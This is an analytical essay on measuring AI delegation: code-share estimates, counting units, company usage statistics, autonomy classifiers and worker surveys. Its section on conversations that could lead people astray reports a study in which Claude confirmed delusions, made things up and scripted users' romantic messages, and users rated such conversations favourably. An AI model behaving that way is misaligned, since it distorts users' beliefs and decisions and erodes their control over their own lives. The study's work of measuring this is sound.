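Most commercial code is private, so classifiers and trace counts can't measure it, but surveys of developers can provide estimates. DX, a company that studies the productivity of software teams, asks developers at more than 500 organisations each quarter how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports an average of 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% the quarter before. Developers who used AI every day put the share at 30.8%.

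The survey can capture AI use that leaves no trace, but it depends on developers' memory. It also averages over developers rather than over code. Suppose one developer merges 900 lines, 90% of them from AI, and another merges 100 lines, 10% from AI. Their average answer is 50%, but AI wrote 82% of the code. If heavy users of AI merge more code, as seems likely, the survey underestimates AI's share of the code even when everyone answers correctly. DX plans to compare its survey with an automatic count.

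The highest figures come from companies reporting on themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on how AI companies delegate their own research, collects some of them. It quotes Anthropic's statement of November 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the share was over 80% in May and in the low single digits in February 2025.

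The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. In the autumn of 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within Anthropic, then added that this held on many teams, "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the company-wide average nearer 50% of merged lines. Counting every useful script, including those that someone ran once and threw away, would bring it closer to 90%. Two reasonable definitions can therefore give figures up to 40 points apart for the same company in the same month. Redwood Research also noted that Amodei had an incentive to make the figure sound high, and argued that only precise, official figures deserve trust. The later 80% and 90% figures at least specify merged code.

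Claims about individuals are less informative. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, January 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code for more than two months. Cherny is only one person, and his job is to build the tool. The published figures for other large firms are older. Daniotti and colleagues point out that their 29% is close to the shares that Microsoft and Amazon reported in the spring of 2025. Companies don't have to update these figures or calculate them the same way as their competitors.

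### One repository, five results

The choice of unit alone can considerably change the measured share of code written by AI. For example, suppose four programmers maintain a ferry company's booking system, and in one month they merge 10,000 lines in 100 commits, including 200 new functions.

Ana uses an agent that signs its work, and it writes 6,000 lines and 90 functions in 10 large commits. Ben uses an agent with the signature switched off, and it writes 2,500 lines and 40 functions in 20 commits. Carla and Dan work by hand, mostly on small repairs, and together write 1,500 lines and 70 functions in 70 commits. In this example, every instrument works perfectly and everyone remembers correctly.

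| Instrument | Unit | Ferry repository | Latest real figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in projects | Project with any trace | Counts as an adopter | 32–38% of GitHub projects, May 2026 |
| Traces in commits | Signed commit | 10 of 100 = 10% | Under 1% to 5.3%, mid-2026 |
| Developer survey | Average of four answers | (100 + 100 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50% | 27.4%, early 2026 |
| Classifier | New function | 130 of 200 = 65% | 29% of US Python functions, end of 2024 |
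| Company records | Merged line | 8,500 of 10,000 = 85% | Over 90% at Anthropic, November 2026 |

The same month of work is 10%, 50%, 65% or 85% AI depending on what is counted, and all four figures are correct. Small differences in working habits and counting rules change the shares further. If Ana's agent saved the same code in 100 small commits instead of 10 large ones, the share of signed commits would rise from 10% to 53% (100 of 190). Agents do differ in this way. Amplifying counts about 45 signed commits for every pull request Claude Code opens, and about one for every pull request Jules opens. If 4,000 of Ana's lines are made-up passenger records for testing, and the company leaves such data out, AI's share of lines falls from 85% to 75%.

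The real figures also differ because they describe different people. RedMonk's projects are established infrastructure, where an error can break thousands of other programs, so maintainers have reason to be careful. Anthropic's engineers are building the tool they use. Neither group represents programmers in general, and nobody has yet applied all four measures to the same large set of repositories. Doing so would be more useful than producing another headline figure, because it would show how much of the spread comes from the units and how much from real differences in use.

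### When the share stops carrying information

The share of code written by AI can't go above 100%, so it becomes less informative as it gets closer to that limit. Suppose AI writes 90 lines for every 10 that people write. Its share rises from 90% to about 95% if its output doubles, but also if its output stays the same and people write half as much. People have given up half of their remaining coding in the second case and none in the first, but an observer who sees only the share can't tell which has happened.

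People can write as much code as before even when AI writes 80% of the total, as Anthropic's own figures show. The Next Web reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2024, with Claude writing over 80% of it. If people wrote almost all of the code in 2024, an AI share of 80% would leave each engineer writing about 1.6 times as much as before, since 20% of an eightfold output is 1.6. An AI share of 90% would leave them writing about 0.8 times as much. This is an illustration and not a finding, because the two figures may not cover exactly the same code, and some of the code counted as human may be unattributed AI code.

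Easy code generation makes this worse because people ask AI for code they would never have written themselves, as they do with web pages. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that GitHub had a billion commits in all of 2025 and was getting 275 million a week by April 2026.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code developers produce with AI ends up in software that people can install. The study covered over 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. After adopting autocomplete and two generations of agents, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines, 2.8 times as many commits and only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions for users).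 Developers choose when to adopt a tool, perhaps at the start of a busy project, but the researchers found no sign that adopters were already becoming more active than their matches before adoption.

If developers had kept doing as much as before and AI accounted for all of the increase, these multiples would put AI's share at 94% of lines, 64% of commits and 23% of releases. The assumption is crude, and AI certainly also replaced some of the old work. But the calculation shows how AI can write a very high share of lines while contributing only modestly to what gets finished. The researchers found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps did not.

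### Measuring the effort instead

One way around the problem is to estimate how much human work the merged code represents. Epoch AI, a research group, tried this on the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and spread it over the days the contributors worked on the change. It then added up the daily hours for each of 41 core contributors.

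A day that adds up to more than 24 hours is one that nobody could have managed alone. Such days made up 8.2% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2.0% a year earlier. (The earlier quarter contains only 101 days of work, so its 2.0% is two days. The next quarter, with 422 days, had 0.7%.)

This measure has no upper limit, and padding barely raises it. The models are told that a 500-line mechanical renaming is quick, while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. In the ferry repository, Ana's 4,000 lines of invented passenger data would add little, while one of Carla's small repairs might add a lot.

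The estimates are uncertain. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no record of the actual hours to check them against. The total is also an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something simpler. Like a share of lines, the measure does not show who decided what to build.

### Is writing code the part that matters?

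Programmers reasonably object to all of these numbers because typing code was never most of the job. Someone has to decide what the program should do, choose a design, check the result and take responsibility for releasing it. Amodei made the same reservation when he originally forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, saying that the programmer would still specify the conditions and the overall design. Robbes and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, in which developers spent 22% of their time evaluating its suggestions and only 14% writing new code. A tool could take over all of that 14% and still leave developers most of the mental work.

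The results of Demirer and colleagues partly support the reply. They attribute the gap between lines of code and releases to the human stages in between, such as review. Their model gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra AI code does little to make up for a shortage of human attention. If AI could already specify and review as well as it writes code, releases should have risen much more than they did. In Ru's terms, people would still be governing work that AI carries out. But the data don't measure how well they govern it, and the human stages may be slow because reviewers are overwhelmed.

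The division of labour the reply describes may not last. Pistillo and colleagues judge that AI companies have delegated decisions less than any other part of their research. Yet they report Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over roughly the same period, the share of merged code written by AI went from "over 80%" to "over 90%". The 26% is less reliable because Anthropic rated its own work and "leading" is harder to define than authorship. But that measure could change more because it started near zero, and it is closer to measuring delegation. An indicator of who sets the direction would now be more useful than a more precise figure for the share of code.

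Repositories may also hold some evidence of how people specify what they want. Among the projects with agent instruction files that Robbes and colleagues studied, more than a third of the newer ones had changed those files in over 20 commits, compared with about 15% of the older ones. This could mean that people keep refining their instructions, a sign of human control that a count of lines misses. But agents sometimes write these files themselves.

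## Reading delegation from AI companies' usage logs

A finished article or program rarely shows how a person and an AI divided the work, but the person's requests to the AI show more. Someone who types "write a post about our new ferry timetable" may publish much the same post as someone who argues with the AI over every paragraph, but their usage logs will differ. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish statistics from these logs.

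### From a message to a percentage

If an office manager types "rewrite this HR complaint" into ChatGPT and the message falls into OpenAI's monthly sample, software removes personal details and passes it, with the earlier messages in the chat, to a language model that classifies it following written instructions. OpenAI's published instructions include this message as an example of one likely to be for work, and "Does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of one that likely isn't. The model also picks a topic, here editing, and matches the message to an activity in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation.

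OpenAI then publishes only totals, and no person reads the messages. It adds a small amount of random noise to each count so that nobody can trace the statistics back to a single message, and it leaves out groups with 100 or fewer requests. The office manager's use makes up a tiny part of figures such as the share of requests related to work, which was 32.2% in September 2026.

Anthropic does much the same for Claude, except that it labels whole conversations where OpenAI labels single messages. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) describes asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts, including some about how far the user left the work to Claude.

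### Automation, augmentation and autonomy

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, sorts conversations with Claude into five types and groups these as automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little or no further input. This includes plain instructions, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, in which the user sends the result back for changes ("make it more casual"). In augmentation, the user works with Claude by developing a piece of work in turns, asking Claude to check the user's own work, or asking it to explain something.

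In Anthropic's data for November 2025, augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations in the chat app. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it grew slightly again by February 2026 because users more often asked Claude to check or explain things. Automation dominates traffic through Anthropic's API, which lets other software call Claude directly, although automation's share fell sharply in February. The latest report, from June 2026, uses the split between augmentation and automation mainly to compare groups in a survey of Claude users.

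On these figures, people who chat with Claude are slowly moving towards collaboration. But the labels describe how a conversation runs, not how much depends on it. Having Claude translate a menu counts as automation, but if someone skips the doctor because of what Claude said about a mole, the conversation probably counts as learning, and so as augmentation, even though they delegated a medical decision.

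Between November and February, chats with Claude became a little more collaborative by one measure, but by another, users in the same chats gave Claude slightly more autonomy, meaning room to decide things for itself. Both can be true, since a person who asks for an explanation takes part in the conversation while leaving Claude to choose what to explain. The two measures therefore don't show a single trend in delegation.

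The June 2026 report relies more on autonomy. Anthropic had a classifier rate each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme). Calculations and translations score low because the numbers or the original text largely determine the answer. Apps, games and presentations score high because there are many ways to make one. Anthropic then compared Claude Code, its coding agent, with ordinary chat. It counted Cowork as chat, although Cowork can also work on long tasks by itself. Autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code and was higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. An average would rise by that much if 37 of every 100 conversations moved up one point.

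Such a gap could arise because people give Claude Code more freedom on the same task, or because they bring it more of the tasks that need freedom, such as building an app. Anthropic compared the same kinds of task and found that about two-thirds of the gap (roughly 0.25 points) came from people delegating them more fully. The remaining third came from the different mix of tasks. For example, a typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of exchange, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

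The choice of model doesn't explain the gap either. Claude Code sessions use Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, far more often than chats do. But among conversations that all used the cheaper Sonnet, Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead. The tool people work in seems to affect how much they delegate, even when the model is the same.

The number of prompts in a conversation doesn't prove whether the person kept control, though. Many Claude Code users keep standing instructions in a file, and a single prompt backed by a carefully written file can determine more of the result than 13 rounds of "shorter, please". In Ru's terms, the autonomy scale gives some indication of who governs the work, but it covers only the choices visible in the conversation, so a writer who had planned the whole post on paper would look the same as one who had no plan.

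As with code, the unit of counting changes the result. Suppose people write 100 posts in chat, using 13 messages for each, and 100 with an agent, using one message for each. The agent accounts for half of the posts and half of the conversations, but only 100 of the 1,400 messages, or 7%. People send fewer messages the more completely they hand over a task, so counting messages understates the most delegated work. Counting the AI's activity overstates it, because Claude Code splits one coding job into many small API calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as distinct tasks. Usage can also be measured in hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hours of interactive agents inside the company outnumbered those of employees six to one by August 2026.

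### Asking, doing and expressing

In its OpenAI Signals statistics, OpenAI sorts messages by what the user wants. Asking means seeking information or advice that helps the user know more or decide better, such as what to look for in a health plan. Doing means requesting output that ChatGPT mainly creates, such as a redrafted email or code. Expressing covers everything else, such as sharing a feeling without wanting an answer or a result.

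The 2025 study that first used these categories found that nearly half of messages were asking, 40% were doing and the rest were expressing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. OpenAI's newer data give these shares separately for work and other use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Outside work, asking was still the largest category.

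People don't necessarily hand more thinking to the AI in "doing" messages than in "asking" ones. Someone who has the AI redraft an email delegates a small chore, but someone who asks about health plans and takes whichever one the answer favours can delegate a decision worth thousands of dollars. Asking also includes plenty of simple curiosity, and one of OpenAI's examples is who was president after Lincoln.

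The topics have changed much more clearly than the intentions. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) went through all 24 spreadsheets in the October 2026 release, which covers a million messages a month.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
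| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The O*NET labels come closer to showing who decides. Rijo (2026) found in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that decisions are now the largest category of American work requests, at 21.6%. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. But the label records only what kind of activity a request resembles. A manager who lists five considerations and asks whether she has missed one would get the same label as a manager who asks which candidate to hire and then hires that person.

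### What happens when coding leaves the chat window

Help with programming, maths and data analysis has fallen by two-thirds as a share of ChatGPT use, according to OpenAI. Counts of AI-written code don't suggest that people have gone back to programming by hand. OpenAI excludes its coding agent, Codex, from these statistics, and its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chat app.

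Such a move can produce a composition effect, in which an average changes because the mix of cases changes, not because any kind of case does. This can make one product look more collaborative while people delegate more overall. Suppose people bring 1,000 tasks to a company's chat app in a month, 400 of them coding. They hand over 200 of the coding tasks and 240 of the others outright, and work through the rest with the AI. Then the company launches a coding agent. The 200 coding tasks that people already handed over move to it, along with another 100 that they used to work through with the AI and now hand over too.

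| | Tasks | Handed over | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app, before | 1,000 | 440 | 44% |
| Chat app, after | 700 | 240 | 34% |
| Coding agent, after | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Both products, after | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

Automation rose by ten points, but an observer who saw only the chat app would report a ten-point fall, even though nobody became more collaborative at any task.

The automated share in chat can mislead in either direction, depending on which tasks people move out of chat. If they had moved 200 of the coding tasks they used to work through with the AI, and no others, the share would have risen to 55% (440 of 800).

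Something like this is happening at Anthropic. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in the chat app and rose by 14% in the API, which includes Claude Code's traffic. Anthropic describes the coding that leaves chat as mostly collaborative and the workflows it moves to as more automated. If so, the move alone would have made the chat app look more automated, so the slight rise in augmentation there probably has other causes. One may be a change in who was chatting and why. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations in three months, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on winter break.

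OpenAI's split between asking and doing has the same weakness. Suppose doing always makes up 55% of work messages and 26% of the rest. If work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of messages, doing would fall from 41% to 35% of the total, even though people were using ChatGPT the same way within each group.

The users have changed too. Adults under 25 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. A retired person who starts asking about recipes lowers the work share even if no office worker uses ChatGPT less. The number of work messages has almost certainly grown. Their share fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, so total messages would have had to grow 1.6-fold for the number of work messages to stay level. ChatGPT went from about 700 million users in September 2025 to more than a billion by August 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption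 has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had doubled the number of different things they had tried.

The remedy is to compare the same kind of task across products, as Anthropic did with Claude Code and chat. For example, a company could publish the number of blog posts written across all its products each quarter and the share that were automated. The public would learn much more from this than from any total for the company's chat app.

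### Conversations that could lead people astray

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 went beyond sorting them by who did the work. After a small model removed the irrelevant conversations, a stronger one rated the rest for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

For beliefs, mild means that the AI let a minor factual error pass, and severe means that it confirmed a delusion or made things up. For judgments, the scale runs from occasionally asking the AI's opinion to systematically leaving moral questions to it. For actions, it runs from asking "should I send this now?" to letting the AI decide across many areas of life. In one cluster of conversations, users delegated their romantic messages to Claude, though it is hard to say what a correct message would be. Over 50 to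 100 exchanges or more, Claude wrote the messages, including the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages almost word for word and came straight back for the next one.

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for distorted judgments or actions was rarer, though each was above one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, but under 1% of those about software, the largest subject with around 40% of the total.

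The rates measure only potential because the researchers couldn't see what users did afterwards and seldom knew what the users valued. Sharma and colleagues compare the users to patients. A doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, so the potential to mislead is always there, but the patient is worse off only if the doctor's choices go against what the patient wants. The researchers also counted signs of actual harm in what users said when they came back to the chat, such as regret at having sent a message the AI had drafted, or steps taken because of a false belief. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of misaligned actions in 0.018%. They found none for value judgments. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice have little reason to return to the chat and report it.

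Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. Even if it wrongly rated only one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be false alarms. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "severe" as agreeing with a human's "moderate". There are also errors in the other direction, because the first, cheaper model kept only about 90% of the conversations it should have. The differences between subjects are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the classifier would have to make very different mistakes about relationships and software to produce a gap of 8% against 1%.

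The study also examined conversations that users sent in as feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, mostly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but the researchers don't claim to know the cause, and they note that the people who send feedback may have changed. A change in the mix of subjects may also have contributed. For example, if software is 40% of conversations and has a rate of 1%, and everything else has a rate of 4%, the overall rate is 2.8%. If software falls to 30%, the overall rate rises to 3.1% even though the rate in each subject stays the same. A shift like this could explain a small rise but hardly a large one.

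Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This held for beliefs, judgments and actions. A user's approval is therefore a poor sign that an exchange left them better able to run their own life, and companies use such approval to train their models. The researchers acknowledge that people may sometimes like being told what to do.

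### Who is missing from the logs, and who keeps them

Privacy rules make the classifiers hard to check. Since nobody reads the sampled messages, researchers have to test the labels on other conversations that they have permission to read, and assume that the error rates will be similar. The web studies show that this assumption often fails. Small errors matter because the reported changes are small. Suppose half of all conversations are automated, and a classifier recognises 90% of those but also wrongly labels 10% of the rest as automated. It reports 50%. If a new version recognises only 86% of the automated conversations, it reports 48%, which would look like a two-point shift towards collaboration even though usage had not changed. The size of Anthropic's "slight" increases is unknown but probably similar.

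Changes of method can distort comparisons over time even more. OpenAI began Signals with 100,000 messages a month, later used 300,000, and moved to a million in October 2026, when it also recalculated earlier months. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the new series doesn't match the old one. The 2025 study put work at less than 30% of messages in June 2025, compared with 32.2% in September 2026, but readers can't tell how much of the apparent rise came from the change of method. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that the rise in information-seeking also looks smaller in the new data than it did before.

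Anthropic's earlier reports each relied on about a week of conversations, which is risky because use varies with the calendar. Personal chats make up around 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic has sampled continuously since June, which removes this problem for later reports but makes them harder to compare with the earlier ones.

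The users of any one AI company are not representative of society. Around 30% of Claude use comes from computing and mathematical work, which employs 4% of Americans. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude drops out of OpenAI's statistics and appears in Anthropic's as a new user. Experienced Claude users hand over tasks outright much less often than newer ones. This might be because people learn to collaborate, but the data also leaves out people who signed up early, disliked Claude and left.

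OpenAI also excludes business and education accounts, people under 18, and anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training. It acknowledges that this understates business use. This is a serious gap for measuring delegation, because companies can build AI into processes in which nobody types a question. The share of two such uses in Anthropic's API traffic, sales outreach and automated trading (which includes proposing specific investments), at least doubled between November and February. OpenAI reports on its business customers separately and with different measures. Its *From assistance to execution* (2026) found that the top tenth of firms get 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical firms. This figure measures how much the AI produces but not whether anyone checks it.

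AI companies have an interest in how their usage data are read. In the paper that launched Signals, OpenAI (2026) suggests that if usage points to augmentation and not replacement, the policy discussion would shift towards productivity and the quality of work, which a company that sells AI would welcome. The title *From asking to doing* describes a change over time, but the main figure behind it compares work with personal use. In 2025, when asking was ahead, OpenAI's message had been that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. The companies' interest shows in what they choose to headline, though the figures may well be right in both cases, and Anthropic did publish a study of how its own product can disempower people.

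Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides an independent count, based on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the United States shared from the year up to June 2026. Health was the largest subject, at one conversation in ten. The Rutgers categories don't match OpenAI's, which put health under practical guidance along with tutoring and how-to advice, so the two counts can't yet be used to confirm each other. The panel also includes only people willing to show researchers their chats, and presumably leaves out some of the most private ones. But its members agreed to take part, so researchers could in principle ask them what they did with an answer.

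## Asking people how much they rely on AI

A survey can reach people who don't appear in an AI company's logs, including those who don't use AI, and it can ask about things that never appear in a chat, such as how long a job would have taken without help. Most surveys ask whether people use AI and how often. Some ask how many hours they spend using it, and a few try to measure dependence.

### Counting users

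Surveys put the share of American workers who use AI anywhere from 13% to 55%, depending on the question. The highest figure is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), which found that by March 2026, 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, such as writing or looking up technical help. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that the polling company Gallup found 52% in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup has counted anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* puts that total at 45% in August 2025. Gallup's latest figures on frequent use, from August 2026, are in its *Artificial Intelligence*.

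The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions a representative sample of adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter. They ask workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share answering yes rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. A smaller share, 39.2%, had used it for work in the past week, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

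| Who counts as a user | Source | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Has used AI for any of 11 job tasks | U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | 55% |
| Uses AI in their role | Kemp, second quarter of 2026 | 52% |
| Uses generative AI for their job | Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | 45% |
| Used it for work last week | The FRED Blog, second quarter of 2026 | 39% |
| Used AI at work on at least one day last week | U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | 38.5% |
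| Uses AI a few times a week or more | Gallup, August 2026 | 32% |
| Uses AI daily | Gallup, August 2026 | 16% |
| Used AI every day last week | U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | 13% |

The survey results are closer than their range suggests. The Census Bureau's 55% includes people who tried AI once and gave it up, and 30% of its users had not used AI at work in the previous week. Excluding that 30% leaves 38.5% of workers (55% × 0.70), almost exactly the weekly figure from the Real-Time Population Survey. The match is a little lucky, because the Census Bureau's definition of AI was broad enough to include voice recognition.

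According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 40.5% of workers in the latest wave of the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026, nearly five points fewer than in May. Each wave reaches about 3,500 workers, so chance alone could easily move the figure by two or three points, but probably not by five. Gallup's share of frequent users, however, rose from 30% to 32% over roughly the same months. It would take another wave or two to tell whether people are really using AI less at work.

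The economists also ask about particular tasks, showing workers the ten that matter most in their occupation and asking which they do and which AI regularly helps with. In Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), they describe AI use among nearly 14,000 workers as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share of workers using it reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks. It is highest, at 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. AI companies can't easily produce such numbers from their logs because they usually have to guess the user's job from the chat. In the working paper behind the summary, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) conclude that log-based measures put too many chats under generic activities that many occupations share.

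Surveys of firms measure adoption by firm rather than by person, so a bank with 50,000 employees and a bakery with five may count equally. Whoever fills in the form may also not know how staff use AI on their own. Gallup's figures suggest that firm surveys could miss some of this use. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of employees used AI but only 47% said their organisation had integrated it, so at least 5% of employees were using AI without knowing of any official adoption. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues combined worker and firm surveys and found much lower adoption in Europe than in the United States. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms account for an important share of the gap. A country's low figure may therefore reflect its mix of industries more than reluctance to hand work to AI.

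### From users to hours

A count of AI users treats someone who asks a chatbot one question on a Friday the same as someone who works with it all week. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick and colleagues tell them apart by estimating hours of use. People who used generative AI for work in the previous week say whether they did so on a single day, on more than one day or every day they worked. They also estimate their active use on such a day, choosing from brackets that run from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Each pair of answers gives a lowest and a highest possible number of hours, and they take the midpoint. Non-users count as zero.

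Adding up the hours gives an indicator for the whole workforce, which one can split into two parts:

**share of work hours spent with AI = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent using it**

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used AI in the past week, and people spent 6.3% of all work hours using it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 16%, so the average user spent about 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week with AI. (This assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks. If users work longer, 16% is slightly too high.)

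The share of work hours spent using AI can rise because more people use it or because each user spends more time on it. The 6.3% share was up from 4.1% in late 2024, while the share of workers using AI each week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. New users account for roughly three-quarters of the increase in the share of hours, and longer use accounts for the rest. By August 2026 the share of hours had fallen to 5.3%. If 39.2% of workers were still using AI each week, each of them would have been using it for 5.4 hours a week.

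The midpoints hide a lot of uncertainty. If someone with a five-day week answers "more than one" workday and "1 to 4 hours", the economists record nine hours, but the person may have used AI for as few as two (two days of one hour) or as many as 16 (four days of four hours). Short sessions are probably more common than long ones, in which case the midpoint overstates the total.

### Hours of use are not hours of thinking replaced

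A survey that asks how long people use AI can miss how much thinking they hand to it. The translator might have used the AI assistant for only ten minutes in the year she accepted everything it proposed for her tax return, although it did a weekend's work. If she had instead spent four hours getting it to explain every entry, she would have reported far more use, yet she might have thought harder than she ever did over her spreadsheet.

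Coding agents widen the gap between the time people spend using AI and the amount of work it does. Bick and colleagues ask about time spent actively using AI, so a developer who types one request and goes to lunch while an agent works for three hours should report only a few minutes. This may partly explain why people in computer and mathematical occupations spent only 15.1% of their hours using AI in the second quarter of 2026, when some AI companies already said it wrote most of their new code.

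Time saved is a more relevant measure. Bick and colleagues ask AI users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports total savings of 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4% in late 2024. The August 2026 figure is 2.1%.

Together, the two measures give a rough idea of how much work people do with AI. Of every 100 hours that people worked in the spring of 2026, they spent 6.3 using AI, and the same work would have taken 102.2 hours without it. If all the savings came from the assisted work, that part would have taken 8.5 hours without AI, or about 8% of the total. We can't tell from the answers whether AI did the thinking in that work or only the typing.

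Respondents also have to imagine a week that didn't happen, and their answers have a ceiling. In the Census Bureau's version of the question, 15% of those who had used AI in the past week chose the highest bracket, more than four hours saved. Someone whom an agent spares five hours and someone whom it spares thirty give the same answer. As agents take on longer jobs, the measured saving will therefore lag further behind the real one. (At the other end, 3% said that AI had cost them extra time.)

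### Scales of dependence

Psychologists measure traits that nobody can observe directly by averaging a person's answers to several related questions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (2026) is a typical example. It surveyed 118 students on AI-related courses at an American university in spring 2026. The students rated 60 statements and questions from 1 to 4. The researchers grouped most of these into eight scales, including one for cognitive reliance, and averaged the answers within each.

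Small scoring decisions can greatly affect the results. The researchers scored "Not Applicable" as 2.5, the middle of the range, so a student who never uses AI and answers "Not Applicable" to every question would score as more reliant than one who uses it every day and answers 2 each time.

Researchers usually check a scale by testing whether people who score high on one question also score high on the others. This shows that the questions are related, but not that they measure dependence on AI. Five questions about phone use would probably pass the same test easily.

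### Gerlich's correlation

This problem affects *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a widely reported study by Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School. It surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and reported a correlation of −0.75 between cognitive offloading and critical thinking. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Here that would be 56%, very high for a questionnaire.

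Another table in the same article gives the correlation between the same two measures as −0.48, which would account for only 23% of the variation. The article doesn't explain the difference. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), published on 10 September, changed neither figure. It replaced a table that had mistakenly duplicated another, and Gerlich stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The replacement table covers how often people do things that need deep concentration, but its main figures for education match those in the table for critical thinking, which is supposed to be a different outcome.

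The survey questions are a bigger problem than the tables. The five on offloading cover how often people use search engines, whether technology has made finding information faster, how often they use devices to remember things, whether they look up answers online instead of working them out, and how dependent they are on digital devices. None of them mentions AI. For critical thinking, participants rated their own habits, such as how often they compare sources and how confident they are of spotting fake news. Gerlich says the survey drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which tests people with reasoning problems, but the printed questionnaire contains none. The study therefore shows that people who say they look things up a lot also tend to say they check sources less, but it doesn't measure a loss of skill.

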